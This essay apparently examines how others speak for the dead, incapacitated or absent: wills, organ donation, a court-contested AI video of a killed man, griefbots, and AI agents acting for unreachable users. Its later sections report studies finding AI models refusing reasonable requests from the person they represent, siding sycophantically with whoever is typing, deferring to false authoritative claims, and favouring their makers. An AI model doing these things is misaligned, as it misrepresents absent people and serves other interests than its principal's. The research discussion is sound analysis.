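Critics answer that the author's life was as good as it would have been if the book had survived, because he had the same mornings at his desk and the same hopes. Feinberg's best reply is that a libel can harm someone who never hears of it, so harm need not be felt. But the victim of the libel still exists when it spreads, so the example doesn't settle whether someone who no longer exists can be harmed. The disagreement is about whether facts outside a life can make that life go worse. People who think a deceived husband is worse off even if he never finds out already accept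 most of what Pitcher's argument requires.

Another view is that we honour dead people's wishes for the sake of the living. People plan better and worry less if they expect others to carry out their wills, and mourners usually want to do what the dead person asked.

Suppose a writer tells his AI agent to delete his unpublished diaries when he dies, and nobody else knows they exist. If Partridge is right, the agent owes the writer nothing and might as well give the diaries to a historian. On Pitcher's and Feinberg's view, deleting them serves an interest the writer really had, although someone else's interest could outweigh it. If only the living matter, a human executor could secretly keep the diaries without alarming anyone. An AI company could not count on secrecy, because its software would handle thousands of estates the same way and its customers would eventually find out. So on either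 of the last two views, an AI should normally follow such instructions. Those two views differ on very old wishes, such as those of someone who died two centuries ago, because ignoring them would not worry anyone alive.

### What a will can and cannot do

A will resembles an advance directive, but judges usually read wills more strictly than doctors read directives. Judges ask what the person meant by the words in the will, and traditionally look at other evidence only if the words are ambiguous. This is partly because the dead cannot contradict anyone who claims to know what they meant, and the people making such claims often stand to inherit.

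Reading a will strictly can produce results that the person plainly did not want. Irving Duke wrote his own will, leaving nearly everything to his wife, or to two charities if the couple died at the same moment. She died five years before him, and the will did not cover that. In *Estate of Duke* (2015), the California Supreme Court decided that judges could correct even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence showed both the mistake and what the person intended when writing the will.

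An AI could help find such evidence in old letters, but its own estimate would be a poor substitute. A 70% probability falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. The court also wanted to know what Duke had meant to write, whereas the usual predictor estimates what he would have chosen if he had thought of the gap.

Judges have more freedom when someone has left money for a charitable purpose that can no longer be carried out. Under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", they can redirect the gift to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery while his will was still in court. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), Massachusetts judges redirected the money to help formerly enslaved people instead of giving it to his heirs. This was close to substituted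 judgment, because the judges looked for the broader aim behind his instruction.

In 1986, a California judge refused to let a foundation spend Beryl Buck's bequest outside wealthy Marin County because its original purpose had not failed, even though the fund had grown to hundreds of millions of dollars and poorer counties nearby needed it more. An AI managing a charitable trust would also be tempted to redirect the money, since it could easily identify a more effective use. But Buck had chosen Marin County, and finding a better cause did not entitle anyone to change her choice.

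The law overrides some wishes of the dead even when they are clear. In most American states, a surviving spouse can claim part of the estate regardless of the will. In 1975, a Missouri court stopped an executor from carrying out Louise Johnston's instruction in her will to demolish her house in St. Louis, because the demolition would have hurt her neighbours and benefited nobody.

### When families overrule organ donors

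A registered organ donor has also left an instruction, but how binding it is depends on the country. The Utah Legislature's *Preclusive effect of anatomical gift, amendment, or revocation* (2023) normally bars anyone other than the donor from amending or revoking the gift. The rule comes from a uniform act, and 47 states have adopted the act's 2006 version, according to the Organ Donation Alliance. In Arkansas, however, Hodder reports that a recent law allows relatives to amend or revoke a donation.

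In the United Kingdom, relatives can stop a donation in practice. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that 167 families overruled a registered or expressed decision to donate in 2025/26. Almost 90% of families supported donation when they knew that their relative had made a clear decision. But families refused in 602 of 1,092 cases (55%) that relied on *deemed consent*, under which the law presumes that most adults agree to donate unless they have said otherwise.

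Doubts about deemed consent are understandable. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 44% of people in England have registered any decision, so silence is weak evidence of what a person wanted. The Dutch government asked every adult to choose and recorded those who did not answer as having "no objection". Silence is therefore slightly better evidence in the Netherlands, but families there still refuse donation in more than half of the cases where the person did not answer.

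Like a signed directive, a "yes" on the register is a decision and not just evidence, but it can be a hasty one. About 89% of English opt-in registrations come through driving licence applications, according to Jansen and colleagues, and many donors may therefore have given the decision little thought. Some of the 167 families may also have known that their relative had changed her mind. Others may have found the operation unbearable, which is a reason to treat them kindly but is not evidence of what the donor wanted.

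Philosophers who deny posthumous interests often conclude that families and donors both have too much power over organ donation. John Harris has argued that a patient waiting for an organ may lose her life, while nobody can make the dead person worse off. If he is right, donors' own refusals should give way too, which few people accept. But even if the dead do have interests, as Feinberg held, a dead person's interest in what happens to her body must be weighed against someone else's interest in staying alive.

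If the widow had registered and her son objected, an AI could show the family when she did so, whether she ever confirmed it and whether she talked about it. It should also ask the son whether he is reporting her change of mind or his own feelings. People could choose who decides by appointing a representative, but Jansen and colleagues found that only 136 people in England had done so.

### Who may open a dead person's accounts

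The widow's email may contain better evidence of her wishes than her medical records do. In the United States, a uniform act on digital assets, which most states have adopted, sets out who may see it after her death. The Arizona Legislature's *User direction for disclosure of digital assets* puts her possible instructions in this order:

1. A direction she gave through the company's *online tool*, a setting for choosing who may see her account, takes priority if she could change it at any time.
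2. If she used no such tool, her will, trust, power of attorney or other record decides.
3. Either kind of direction overrides the company's ordinary terms of service, unless she accepted the relevant term by a separate and deliberate act.

The first rule applies even when the will is newer than the account setting. If the widow named her son in a setting ten years ago and her daughter in a will last year, the company should follow the setting. The will is probably better evidence of her latest wishes, but a company can check a setting in seconds and would have to interpret a will. If she left no direction, her executor can generally get a list of her messages but not their contents.

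An AI agent that already has her password could read everything, so it needs to distinguish access from permission. Even if she wanted her daughter to see her messages, she may not have wanted a company to use them to build a talking copy of her.

### Christopher Pelkey's video

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke of forgiveness. The likeness also thanked the people who had come and told Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends", according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*.

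The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and added that the forgiveness seemed genuine. KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting* reports that he also noted that Pelkey's family had wanted the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it". Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that this was the longest term available and more than the nine years prosecutors had requested.

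On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Prosecutors had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things and had written a script consistent with one of his own statements. The judges wrote that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his actual voice. Pelkey's likeness said at the start of the video that AI had recreated it, but later called the video "a true representation" of who he was. The judges wrote that no disclaimer could cure that error.

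The video combined three things that a court needs to consider separately. The likeness came from Pelkey's picture and a profile of his voice. The words came from Wales, as she confirmed to Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. The evidence of what he would have wanted was her knowledge of him, the statement he had written and the memories of others who spoke. The likeness added nothing to that evidence (its likelihood ratio was 1), because the same software could have made the same face demand the longest possible sentence.

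Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the appeal judges allowed the part of the video that showed genuine footage of Pelkey. Their reasoning about attribution is convincing, but the video's effect on the sentence is harder to judge. A message of forgiveness might be expected to help a defendant, but Lang imposed a longer sentence than prosecutors wanted. The appeal judges admitted that the record did not show precisely how he had used the video, though they had no doubt that it played a part.

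Wales also has a reasonable defence. She told Gault that she wanted to sway the judge, as victims' relatives usually do, and that courts took years to accept photographs. But a photograph records something that happened, and Pelkey never spoke these words. One point in favour of her account is that the message she gave her brother was more forgiving than her family's. She is willing to read the script herself at the new hearing. The judge would hear the same words but know they were hers, and he could ask how she knew what her brother would have said.

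If a language model had written the script from Pelkey's messages, the script would still have been a guess, which might have been better or worse than his sister's. An AI representing a dead person should quote that person's real words with their dates and give its own inferences in the third person. For example, it could say that Pelkey's letters suggest he would have forgiven Horcasitas, without using Pelkey's face or voice.

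### Simulations for sale

Companies now sell chatbots and avatars that imitate people's dead relatives. The Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska examined the risks in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) by imagining such products. In one story, a woman enjoys talking to a simulation of her grandmother until it starts to advertise food delivery in her grandmother's voice. In another, a father secretly buys a twenty-year subscription so that his children can talk to him after his death. One of the children finds the messages exhausting but can't stop them.

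Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to get consent from both the person who supplies the data and the person who talks to the simulation, and to give users a dignified way to end it. In the father's case, his own consent is not enough because, even if the dead have interests, it is hard to see how those interests could include a claim on his daughter's attention every evening for twenty years. The grandmother's case is a simple form of *proxy capture*, in which a representative serves somebody else's interests while claiming to serve the person represented.

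Recent laws deal mainly with the commercial value of a likeness. Since January 2025, California has required consent from whoever holds the rights before anyone uses a digital replica of certain dead people in a film or sound recording. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. These laws would stop a studio from simulating a dead actor without consent, but they offer much less protection against a relative who approves of the simulation, because the relative may be the one entitled to consent. A person who objects to being simulated therefore has reason to write that down and choose an executor who agrees.

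### Acting for someone who will come back

A neighbour sees water running under the front door of a house whose owner is abroad. She has no authority to hire a plumber, but most people would want her to. Roman lawyers developed a rule for such cases, *negotiorum gestio* (managing another person's affairs without instructions), and many civil-law countries still have a version of it.

European scholars restated it as *benevolent intervention* in a model code, the *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009). The neighbour must act mainly to benefit the owner and have a reasonable ground for acting. She has no such ground if she had a reasonable chance to find out what he wanted and didn't take it, or if she should have known that he would object. If she meets these conditions, he must repay what she reasonably spent.

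Germany's civil code also requires someone who steps in for an absent owner to tell him as soon as she practicably can, and then to wait for his decision unless waiting would be dangerous. If she should have realised that he would not want her to step in, she can owe him damages even if she did the work carefully.

English law has been more restrictive. In 1886, Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs." But judges have made exceptions for necessity. When nobody came to collect a horse from a railway station, the railway company put it in a stable, and in 1874 a court made the owner pay the bill.

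During longer absences, someone needs formal authority to act for the missing person. Before 2019, the relatives of a missing person in England and Wales often could not deal with the person's mortgage or bank account. The Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017 now lets a court appoint a guardian, usually once the person has been missing for at least 90 days. The appointment can last up to four years, and the guardian must act in the missing person's best interests.

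An absent person who returns can also *ratify* an unauthorised act, which means adopting it so that the law treats it as authorised from the beginning. Under American agency law, this generally works only if the person knows the important facts and accepts the whole transaction, including the unfavourable parts. The dead cannot ratify an act themselves. An agent cannot treat possible ratification as permission in advance, because the absent person may return and refuse.

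### When an AI agent can't reach its user

These rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy, because it is not a legal person, but they suit its situation well. Suppose a marine biologist lets an agent handle her email and small payments while she spends ten days on a ship without a connection. If her neighbour reports a burst pipe, the agent should try the ship's office and then call a plumber, because she would almost certainly approve and waiting would make the damage worse.

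An offer for her vintage car is harder. A collector will pay £12,000 but wants an answer before she returns. From her messages, the agent estimates an 80% chance that she would accept. If she does want to sell, this offer is £1,000 better than she could get later. If she doesn't, losing the car would be £5,000 worse for her than keeping it. The collector would keep the offer open until she returns for a non-refundable £100. On average, the agent's options are worth:

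- **accepting now:** 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £5,000 = −£200
- **letting the offer lapse:** £0
- **paying for more time:** 0.8 × £1,000 − £100 = £700

The agent should pay the £100 for more time if her instructions allow it to spend that much. This is the best option unless the agent is at least 98% sure that she would sell, because she can correct its guess and the sale would be hard to undo. If she were dead, the extra time would be worth much less, since it would only let her executor search for evidence.

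Some acts are less reversible than they look. If the agent cancels an absent person's storage subscription, the company may delete her photographs. If it forwards a private message, it can't make the recipient forget it. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, for example if her house insurance expires while she is away. The agent therefore has to compare what she could still undo under each option, including inaction.

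The software should also avoid pretending to be her. If it writes to the collector in her style and signs her name, he may reasonably think she has sold him the car. It should instead tell him that she is at sea and will decide when she returns, so that he knows he is dealing with software and that nobody has agreed to sell.

When she gets back, the agent should give her a list of what it did, why, and how to reverse it. She may be pleased about the plumber and annoyed about the £100, because she wouldn't have sold her late father's car at any price. The agent can then lower its estimate for the next offer.

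## How do proxies' own interests distort what is said for someone else?

Unlike the biologist's agent, who had nothing to gain from the sale of her car, most people who speak for someone else have something to gain or lose. *Proxy capture* occurs when a representative, human or AI, serves a proxy's interests while claiming to serve the represented person's. An executor who sells the family house cheaply to his own brother is a clear example, but a captured proxy doesn't have to lie. A tired daughter may sincerely believe that her father would want to move into a nursing home, but would believe something else if looking after him were easier.

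Projection, the honest mistake of attributing one's own preferences to someone else, can lead to the same wrong answer as self-interest. If the widow's son wants the feeding tube because he would want one himself, he would say the same if he had his own home and no share in her estate. But if he wants it because he will have to move out when she dies, having his own home would change what he says she wants. Doctors can rarely be sure whether a proxy is projecting or acting from self-interest, because they cannot see how the same family would decide with different finances.

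The people who know someone best also tend to have the most at stake. Timothy Kirk, a philosopher at the City University of New York, told Relias Media that patients are urged to appoint the people closest to them, who are "almost guaranteed to have conflicts of interest". The widow's son lives in her house, so he has probably heard more of her opinions than anyone, but he could also lose his home if she dies. If the doctors excluded him, they would remove the conflict but lose much of the evidence of what she wants.

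### What relatives stand to gain or lose

The prospect of an inheritance can bias a proxy for or against life-prolonging treatment. The daughter, who wants comfort care, also has a financial interest, because an early death would save the widow's estate years of nursing-home fees.

The best data on money and the timing of death come from changes in tax law. Eliason and Ohlsson (2013) studied deaths around the repeal of Sweden's inheritance tax. Compared with people whose estates had no tax to save, those with a tax incentive were 10 percentage points more likely to die the day after the repeal than the day before. Kopczuk and Slemrod (2001), in *Dying to Save Taxes*, found a small effect of taxes on the timing of death in American estate-tax returns. They could not rule out that families had altered the reported date of death, but they found more sign of people dying later than sooner. They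 took this as evidence that the effect was at least partly real.

Neither result shows that relatives manipulated anyone's treatment, since dying people may hold on for their heirs' sake. But some relatives do bring up the timing of a death. In Medical Economics' *Death or taxes*, a doctor recalls telling a woman that her mother, who had stopped eating and drinking, would probably die within days. The daughter replied that, according to the family's lawyer, it would be "much better if Mother died after the first of the year", when a higher tax exemption would save the estate more than $100,000. If the doctor had then asked her whether her mother would want a drip, her answer would have been very weak evidence of her mother's wishes.

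Pensions and subsidised tenancies often end when the person dies, which gives relatives who depend on them a reason to prolong treatment. Kirk describes a common case in which a surrogate lives with the patient in subsidised housing for which only the patient qualifies. The surrogate would lose the home if the patient died or moved permanently into a nursing home. Such a surrogate has reason to oppose comfort care and to insist that the patient can manage at home.

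The burden of care usually biases proxies in the other direction, toward stopping treatment. Some patients ask a relative to give up a job, move in and look after them full time. After three years of this, a son may take his mother's remark that she is "a nuisance to everyone" as a wish to stop treatment, when she only wanted him to reassure her.

Grief and guilt may distort more decisions than money does. Margot Eves, a bioethicist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Relias Media that surrogates put their own wishes first, or seem to, mainly because of the emotional burden. Some are afraid of being alone. In her example, a woman told her doctor that she did not want a breathing tube or CPR, and then became too confused to decide. Her husband asked for both, although she had not seen a doctor in the 38 years he had known her. He may have had no financial motive, but if he refused treatment, he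 would lose his wife and have to live with his decision.

### Guardians, hospitals and insurers

Professional proxies are less likely to be grieving, but they have to be paid. In the United States, a court may let a guardian charge fees to the estate of the person under guardianship, according to *Literature Review of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2022), written for the National Institute of Justice. The guardian then earns more the longer the guardianship lasts, and the person whose estate pays may be unable to object. But a New York court commission reported in 2005 that most appointments involved fairly small estates and generated insignificant fees.

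Hospitals have an interest in who becomes a guardian and how quickly. A patient who is well enough to leave but has nobody to agree to a nursing home occupies an expensive bed until a court appoints a guardian. Teaster and colleagues describe a "hospital-to-guardianship pipeline", in which courts routinely appoint guardians without fully reviewing what the patient needs.

Each extra day in intensive care costs a hospital money if it is paid a fixed sum per admission, but brings money in if it charges for each service. An insurer usually saves money when treatment stops. The widow's doctors may know nothing about these incentives but still work under discharge targets that reflect them.

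### When the patient wants her family to benefit

A choice that benefits the family may also be the one the patient would have made. *Dying Tax Free* (Kirk and Luck, 2010) discusses a patient who told her proxy, in an advance directive, to consider estate tax when making end-of-life decisions. A proxy who ignored the tax would have disobeyed her. Mellgard and Appel (2022) argue in *Death, taxes and uncertainty* that many patients care as much about their family's finances as about their own life and health. They think the difficult cases are those in which a surrogate acts in good faith on the patient's values and also profits from the decision.

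Kirk says he has often learned that patients were deliberately choosing what was best for their families. In the housing case, the patient might want to go home so that her relative can keep the home. Similarly, Howard and colleagues cite research showing that one of patients' three main goals for surrogate decisions is to minimise the burden on their family.

An AI that treated every profitable choice as suspect would therefore misrepresent many people. It should look for evidence that the patient wanted the proxy's benefit to count. If the widow told her accountant that she would rather leave the house to her children than spend it on a nursing home, her daughter could profit from choosing comfort care and still represent her faithfully. If the only evidence is the daughter's own statement that "Mum wouldn't want to use up the money", the doctors have a much weaker basis for judging what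 the widow wanted.

### How often proxies abuse their power

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the most recent official figures for England and Wales. The office registers *powers of attorney*, documents in which people authorise someone else to act for them, and investigates complaints about the holders and about court-appointed deputies. At the end of March 2026, it had 10.6 million powers on its register. During the year:

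- people raised 13,183 concerns, 17% more than the year before
- the office accepted 3,645 of them for investigation and directed the rest to other services
- it closed 2,982 investigations, which took an average of 198 working days against a target of 70
- 13% of investigations, or roughly 390, led to action in the Court of Protection.

That is about one concern for every 800 registered powers. The register includes powers not yet used because the person still has capacity, so the rate among powers in use must be higher. In the report, 82% of investigations needed no further action, but this figure combines cases where investigators found no evidence with cases where their involvement solved the problem.

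Two of the office's examples show how similar self-interest and honest failure can look from outside. In one, a care home tried to evict a resident because her attorneys had not paid the fees. Investigators found no mismanagement. The attorneys were overwhelmed by the choice between selling the property and deferring payment. In the other, the attorneys had refused to produce accounts. Bank records showed that the person they represented was in debt, and investigators concluded that the attorneys had probably misused the money and neglected the person's care, which led to serious injuries. The court revoked both powers of attorney.

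American figures are much worse. Nobody knows how many adults have guardians. The best estimate is 1.3 million, and an earlier one allowed for anything from under 1 million to over 3 million. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog usually called GAO, concluded in 2016 that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown, and Teaster and colleagues found no reliable estimate six years later. The studies they collected all count something narrower:

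| Cases examined | Finding | Why it gives no overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 closed cases that GAO selected in 2010 | Guardians improperly took $5.4 million from 158 people | GAO chose cases in which abuse had occurred |
| 139 Minnesota guardianships of money with the worst audit grade | 31 involved exploitation on a broad definition, but only one professional was convicted | Auditors had already flagged these accounts |
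| More than 55,000 Texas guardianships | In 5,261, the person had died and the guardian had not told the judge | Missing paperwork is not proof of abuse |
| 102 proxies with confirmed abuse in parts of six states | 90 held powers of attorney, 7 managed benefits and 5 were guardians | It doesn't say how many proxies of each kind there were |

The last row suggests that research on guardians alone would miss most of the problem. It doesn't show that a power of attorney is more dangerous than a guardianship, because powers of attorney may be far more common.

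Surveys don't depend on someone making a complaint. Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, questioned a random sample of 4,156 New Yorkers aged 60 and over. In the past year, 2.7% had experienced financial exploitation by anyone, including people with no legal authority over them. The risk rose by about 16% with each additional household member other than a spouse. But the researchers interviewed only people without cognitive impairment, so they left out the people whom proxies represent.

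Most abuse goes uncounted for several reasons. The victim may not recognise it, or may depend on the abuser for meals and visits. Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann explain in *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse* that a power of attorney is a private contract that most American states don't require anyone to register. Nobody routinely checks what the holder does. Police rarely record this kind of theft separately from other financial crime. They may also regard abuse by a guardian as a civil matter, while social workers assume the court is dealing with it.

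The Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) notes that American states have no uniform definition of who these services are for, so agencies don't all count the same people. In England and Wales, the Public Guardian's oversight ends when the person dies, though other relatives may not see the bank statements until then.

Nearly all of these figures concern money, neglect or injury. They don't measure how often surrogates misreport what a patient would want in order to get a medical decision that suits them. That would be much harder to detect than missing money, because a conversation leaves no equivalent of a bank record.

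### How people could capture an AI

An AI is appealing as a representative partly because it doesn't stand to inherit anything from the person it speaks for. But the people who decide whom it works for and what it reads have interests of their own, and the AI may present their position as a neutral finding.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested whether 13 leading AI models stay loyal to the person they represent while talking to someone with opposing interests, such as a buyer trying to find out the lowest price a car's owner would accept. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of the tests, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented. Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents.

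These results are fairly encouraging for the car's owner, who briefs the agent herself, but the widow can't brief anyone. If her son sets up the agent and describes the case, an agent with a perfect score on this test might defend his position against his sister's. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that a loyal model must judge whose interests it represents, and that training a model to be more capable doesn't by itself teach it this. A hospital therefore can't assume that a better model will recognize on its own that the widow is its client.

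Whoever supplies the records can change the answer without lying, by choosing which genuine records to include. In the ventilator case, the 70% estimate combined the man's remark about a neighbour with his earlier acceptance of a ventilator. A relative who supplied only the earlier acceptance would get 48%, and one who supplied only the remark would get 79%. Because 79% is above the 75% threshold, even a model that reported its estimate accurately would then recommend withholding ventilation.

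Records can also look more authoritative than they are. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four current models factual questions they could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was only the user's opinion. A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models were swayed nearly as much when the user only said the tool had returned it. If the same holds for medical histories, a son who types "her notes say she wanted everything done" could influence a model almost as much as the notes themselves.

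### Sycophancy and the person who isn't there

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. When a patient can't join the conversation, a sycophantic model may side with whichever relative is typing.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts about personal conflicts. Other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in each one, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also had people discuss real conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often.

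That last result is the most relevant to surrogates, because their job is to consider the absent person's point of view. But it came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had deliberately made one of the models sycophantic.

Another test looks for *moral sycophancy*, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes as affirming the user's side of a conflict, whichever side it is. Researchers describe the same conflict to a model twice, once from each person's perspective, and check whether it affirms the user's side both times. If the widow's children each consulted the same chatbot on the way to the hospital, each might get a response supporting their own side and arrive more certain than before.

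The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the facts stay much the same. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models accepted the narrator's interpretation of an ambiguous situation in 13 of 36 first-person accounts, compared with 7 of 36 third-person accounts. A gap of six responses could be chance, but the effect of wording is easy to test on a larger scale.

These studies don't show that a model will misstate an incapacitated person's wishes. Most of the people in them asked whether they had behaved well or gave a wrong answer to a factual question, whereas a surrogate asks what someone else would choose. A more direct test would give a model the same medical records several times and change only who is asking. If the model estimated the widow's chance of refusing the tube at 60% when her son asked and 80% when her daughter did, nothing in her records could explain the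 difference.

Not all agreement is sycophantic. If the son produces a dated letter in which his mother asks for every possible treatment, the model should change its estimate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic when it sacrifices the quality of the model's reasoning, but not when it is a proper response to new evidence.

Shapira and colleagues found that a model's resistance to pressure is hard to separate from its resistance to good information. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions. A hospital that chose the most resistant model as the safer representative might get one that resists a son's pressure but also ignores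 his mother's letter about her own wishes.

The models also deferred about as much when told the user would never see the answer, so hiding the output from relatives would not solve the problem if their claims were still in the input.

### Who passes on the answer, and who approves of it

The relative who passes on a model's answer to the others can slant it. The son could report the 70% estimate as "even the computer isn't sure", while his sister could report it as "the computer says she'd refuse". A model can make this easier by opening with support for the user's favoured conclusion and giving an important qualification only later, because a relative who reads out just the first two sentences at a family meeting will omit the qualification. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, penalises such answers.

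People already use chatbots to settle arguments. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) reports interviews with young American adults. One participant described telling the other person in a dispute that they could ask the chatbot, and another worried that "AI can have bias in your favor".

Capture can also happen during training. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will reward it for taking the user's side. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that existing human ratings used to train models already reward this behaviour.

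Removing the ratings might not be enough. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sycophancy arises even though nobody rewards agreement, because users check answers that confirm their beliefs less carefully than answers that surprise them. A hospital could create the same incentive by reviewing its predictor only when a family complains. Relatives will complain when the predictor contradicts them, but the patient cannot complain when it misrepresents her. If the hospital then adjusted the predictor to reduce complaints, it would be training it to please the relatives, although its purpose is to represent the patient.

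### The hospital and the AI company

Hospitals, like relatives, could skew the software to serve their own interests. Five of the 26 surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care. Predictors were not yet in use, so the five had not seen this happen, but their fear is reasonable because a hospital that loses money on long stays would gain from a model that overestimates how many patients would refuse treatment.

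The hospital could change the recommendation without tampering with the prediction. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that a patient would refuse ventilation. If a manager decided that wrongly withholding ventilation was only twice as bad as wrongly giving it, instead of three times, the same estimate would favour withholding. Accuracy tests would not detect this, because the model would be the same. Families who want to know whether the hospital's costs have affected a recommendation therefore need to know who set the threshold, as well as how accurate the model is.

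The company that makes the model has interests too. A company that fears lawsuits over deaths may prefer a model that leans towards treatment, while one that sells mainly to insurers may prefer one that leans against it. There is no direct evidence of either, but Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some models favour their makers in another setting. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler about their own company's controversies than other models were. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

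Finke and Casper don't know whether the four companies intended this bias. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always favoured its maker and never anyone else. They needed thousands of answers to detect the bias, and a user would not notice it in an ordinary conversation. The widow's children would see a single answer about their mother and could not tell from it whether the model favoured the company that built it.

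## How much should an AI believe a witness who stands to gain?

A widow's son who will lose his home if she dies may still be telling the truth about what she wanted. An AI could lose some of the best evidence available by ignoring him, but it could end up serving his interests instead of hers if it simply took his word. Judges have faced this problem for centuries, mostly in disputes over dead people's money, and have tried several rules.

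### Dead man's statutes

At common law, the parties to a lawsuit could not testify in it. England stopped disqualifying interested witnesses in 1843, and American states followed. But if one party to a deal had died, the survivor could now describe it however he liked. Most states therefore passed *dead man's statutes*, which limit what an interested person can say in court about dealings with someone who has died.

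New York's dead man's statute dates from 1851. In a civil trial, someone who would gain from the result may not testify for himself, against the estate, about a conversation or personal dealing with the dead person. The rule also protects some people with a mental illness. *Dead Man's Statute*, a guide for judges from the New York State courts, lists protecting estates from false claims that the dead person can no longer refute as one of the rule's main purposes.

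The ban has large gaps, most of them sensible. An interested person may testify against his own interest. Disinterested witnesses may describe the same conversation, and judges accept documents if a disinterested person authenticates them. The rule applies only when a court is deciding the merits of a case, so it would not stop the widow's son from telling a doctor what his mother said.

New York judges use a crude test to decide whether a witness has an interest in a case. They ask whether the witness will directly gain or lose from the judgment, and one court held that the interest must be financial. Being married to an heir doesn't count. In a 1945 case, a witness gave his stock to his sister just before he testified, which made him legally disinterested. An AI should trust such a witness hardly any more after the gift than before it. The financial test also ignores emotional interests,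 such as a husband's fear of being alone.

The usual criticism is that these statutes silence honest witnesses to stop dishonest ones. In one New York dispute over a faulty deed, a widow could not testify that she had watched her late husband measure the land he meant to sell. Tucker (2000), in *Colorado Dead Man's Statute*, adds that the rules are hard to apply. Colorado's statute had nine exceptions and had led to more than eighty published decisions, about 47 of them on who was "directly interested". By then, 31 states and the District of Columbia had repealed or amended their statutes.

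### Corroboration, influence and proof

Many of the states that changed their statutes still required corroboration or some other sign of truthfulness, according to Tucker. That is better than barring the witness from testifying, but a judge who treats corroboration as all-or-nothing may believe the whole story once there is a little support for it. The support also has to be independent. If the son's only corroboration is an email in which he told his wife about the conversation, the doctors still have only his word.

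Testimony against the witness's own interest needs less supporting evidence. In *Cale v. Napier* (1991), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia considered the last will of Dora Cale, who had nine children. Her son William wanted to testify against the will, although by his side's figures it gave him $22,720 and the previous will gave him only $19,344.99. The judges said such testimony is admissible if it is so far against the witness's interest that a reasonable person would not give it without believing it. They left the trial judge to decide whether William's testimony met that test.

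They also cited an Illinois case in which a difference of about $100 was enough. That seems too generous. Someone might happily give up $100, or even William's $3,400, to help one sibling or spite another. An AI can give the testimony more weight the more the witness sacrifices, whereas a judge ruling on admissibility must either admit it or exclude it.

A document can also carry the wishes of someone who stands to gain, as Cale's will may have. Cale had told her lawyer that she wanted to treat her children equally. After her husband died she moved in with one daughter, and within months she signed a will that left several of the others $500 each. Her doctor described her as confused and disoriented, and a bank officer had heard the daughter telling Cale what to say on the telephone. West Virginia judges never presume *undue influence*, meaning pressure that replaces a person's wishes with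 someone else's, but they held that a jury should have considered this evidence.

New York law can require a person who benefited to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they used no undue influence. New York Appellate Digest's *Whether a Confidential Relationship Existed With Decedent Is a Question of Fact* summarises a 2013 decision on this rule, which applies when one side of a relationship is weak, dependent or trusting and the stronger side probably took unfair advantage. A family tie alone does not trigger the rule.

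An AI reading an advance directive should ask who drafted it, who was in the room and whether the patient depended on them. If an heir typed the directive for a frail patient and nobody else discussed it with him, it may be little better evidence of the patient's wishes than the heir's own account.

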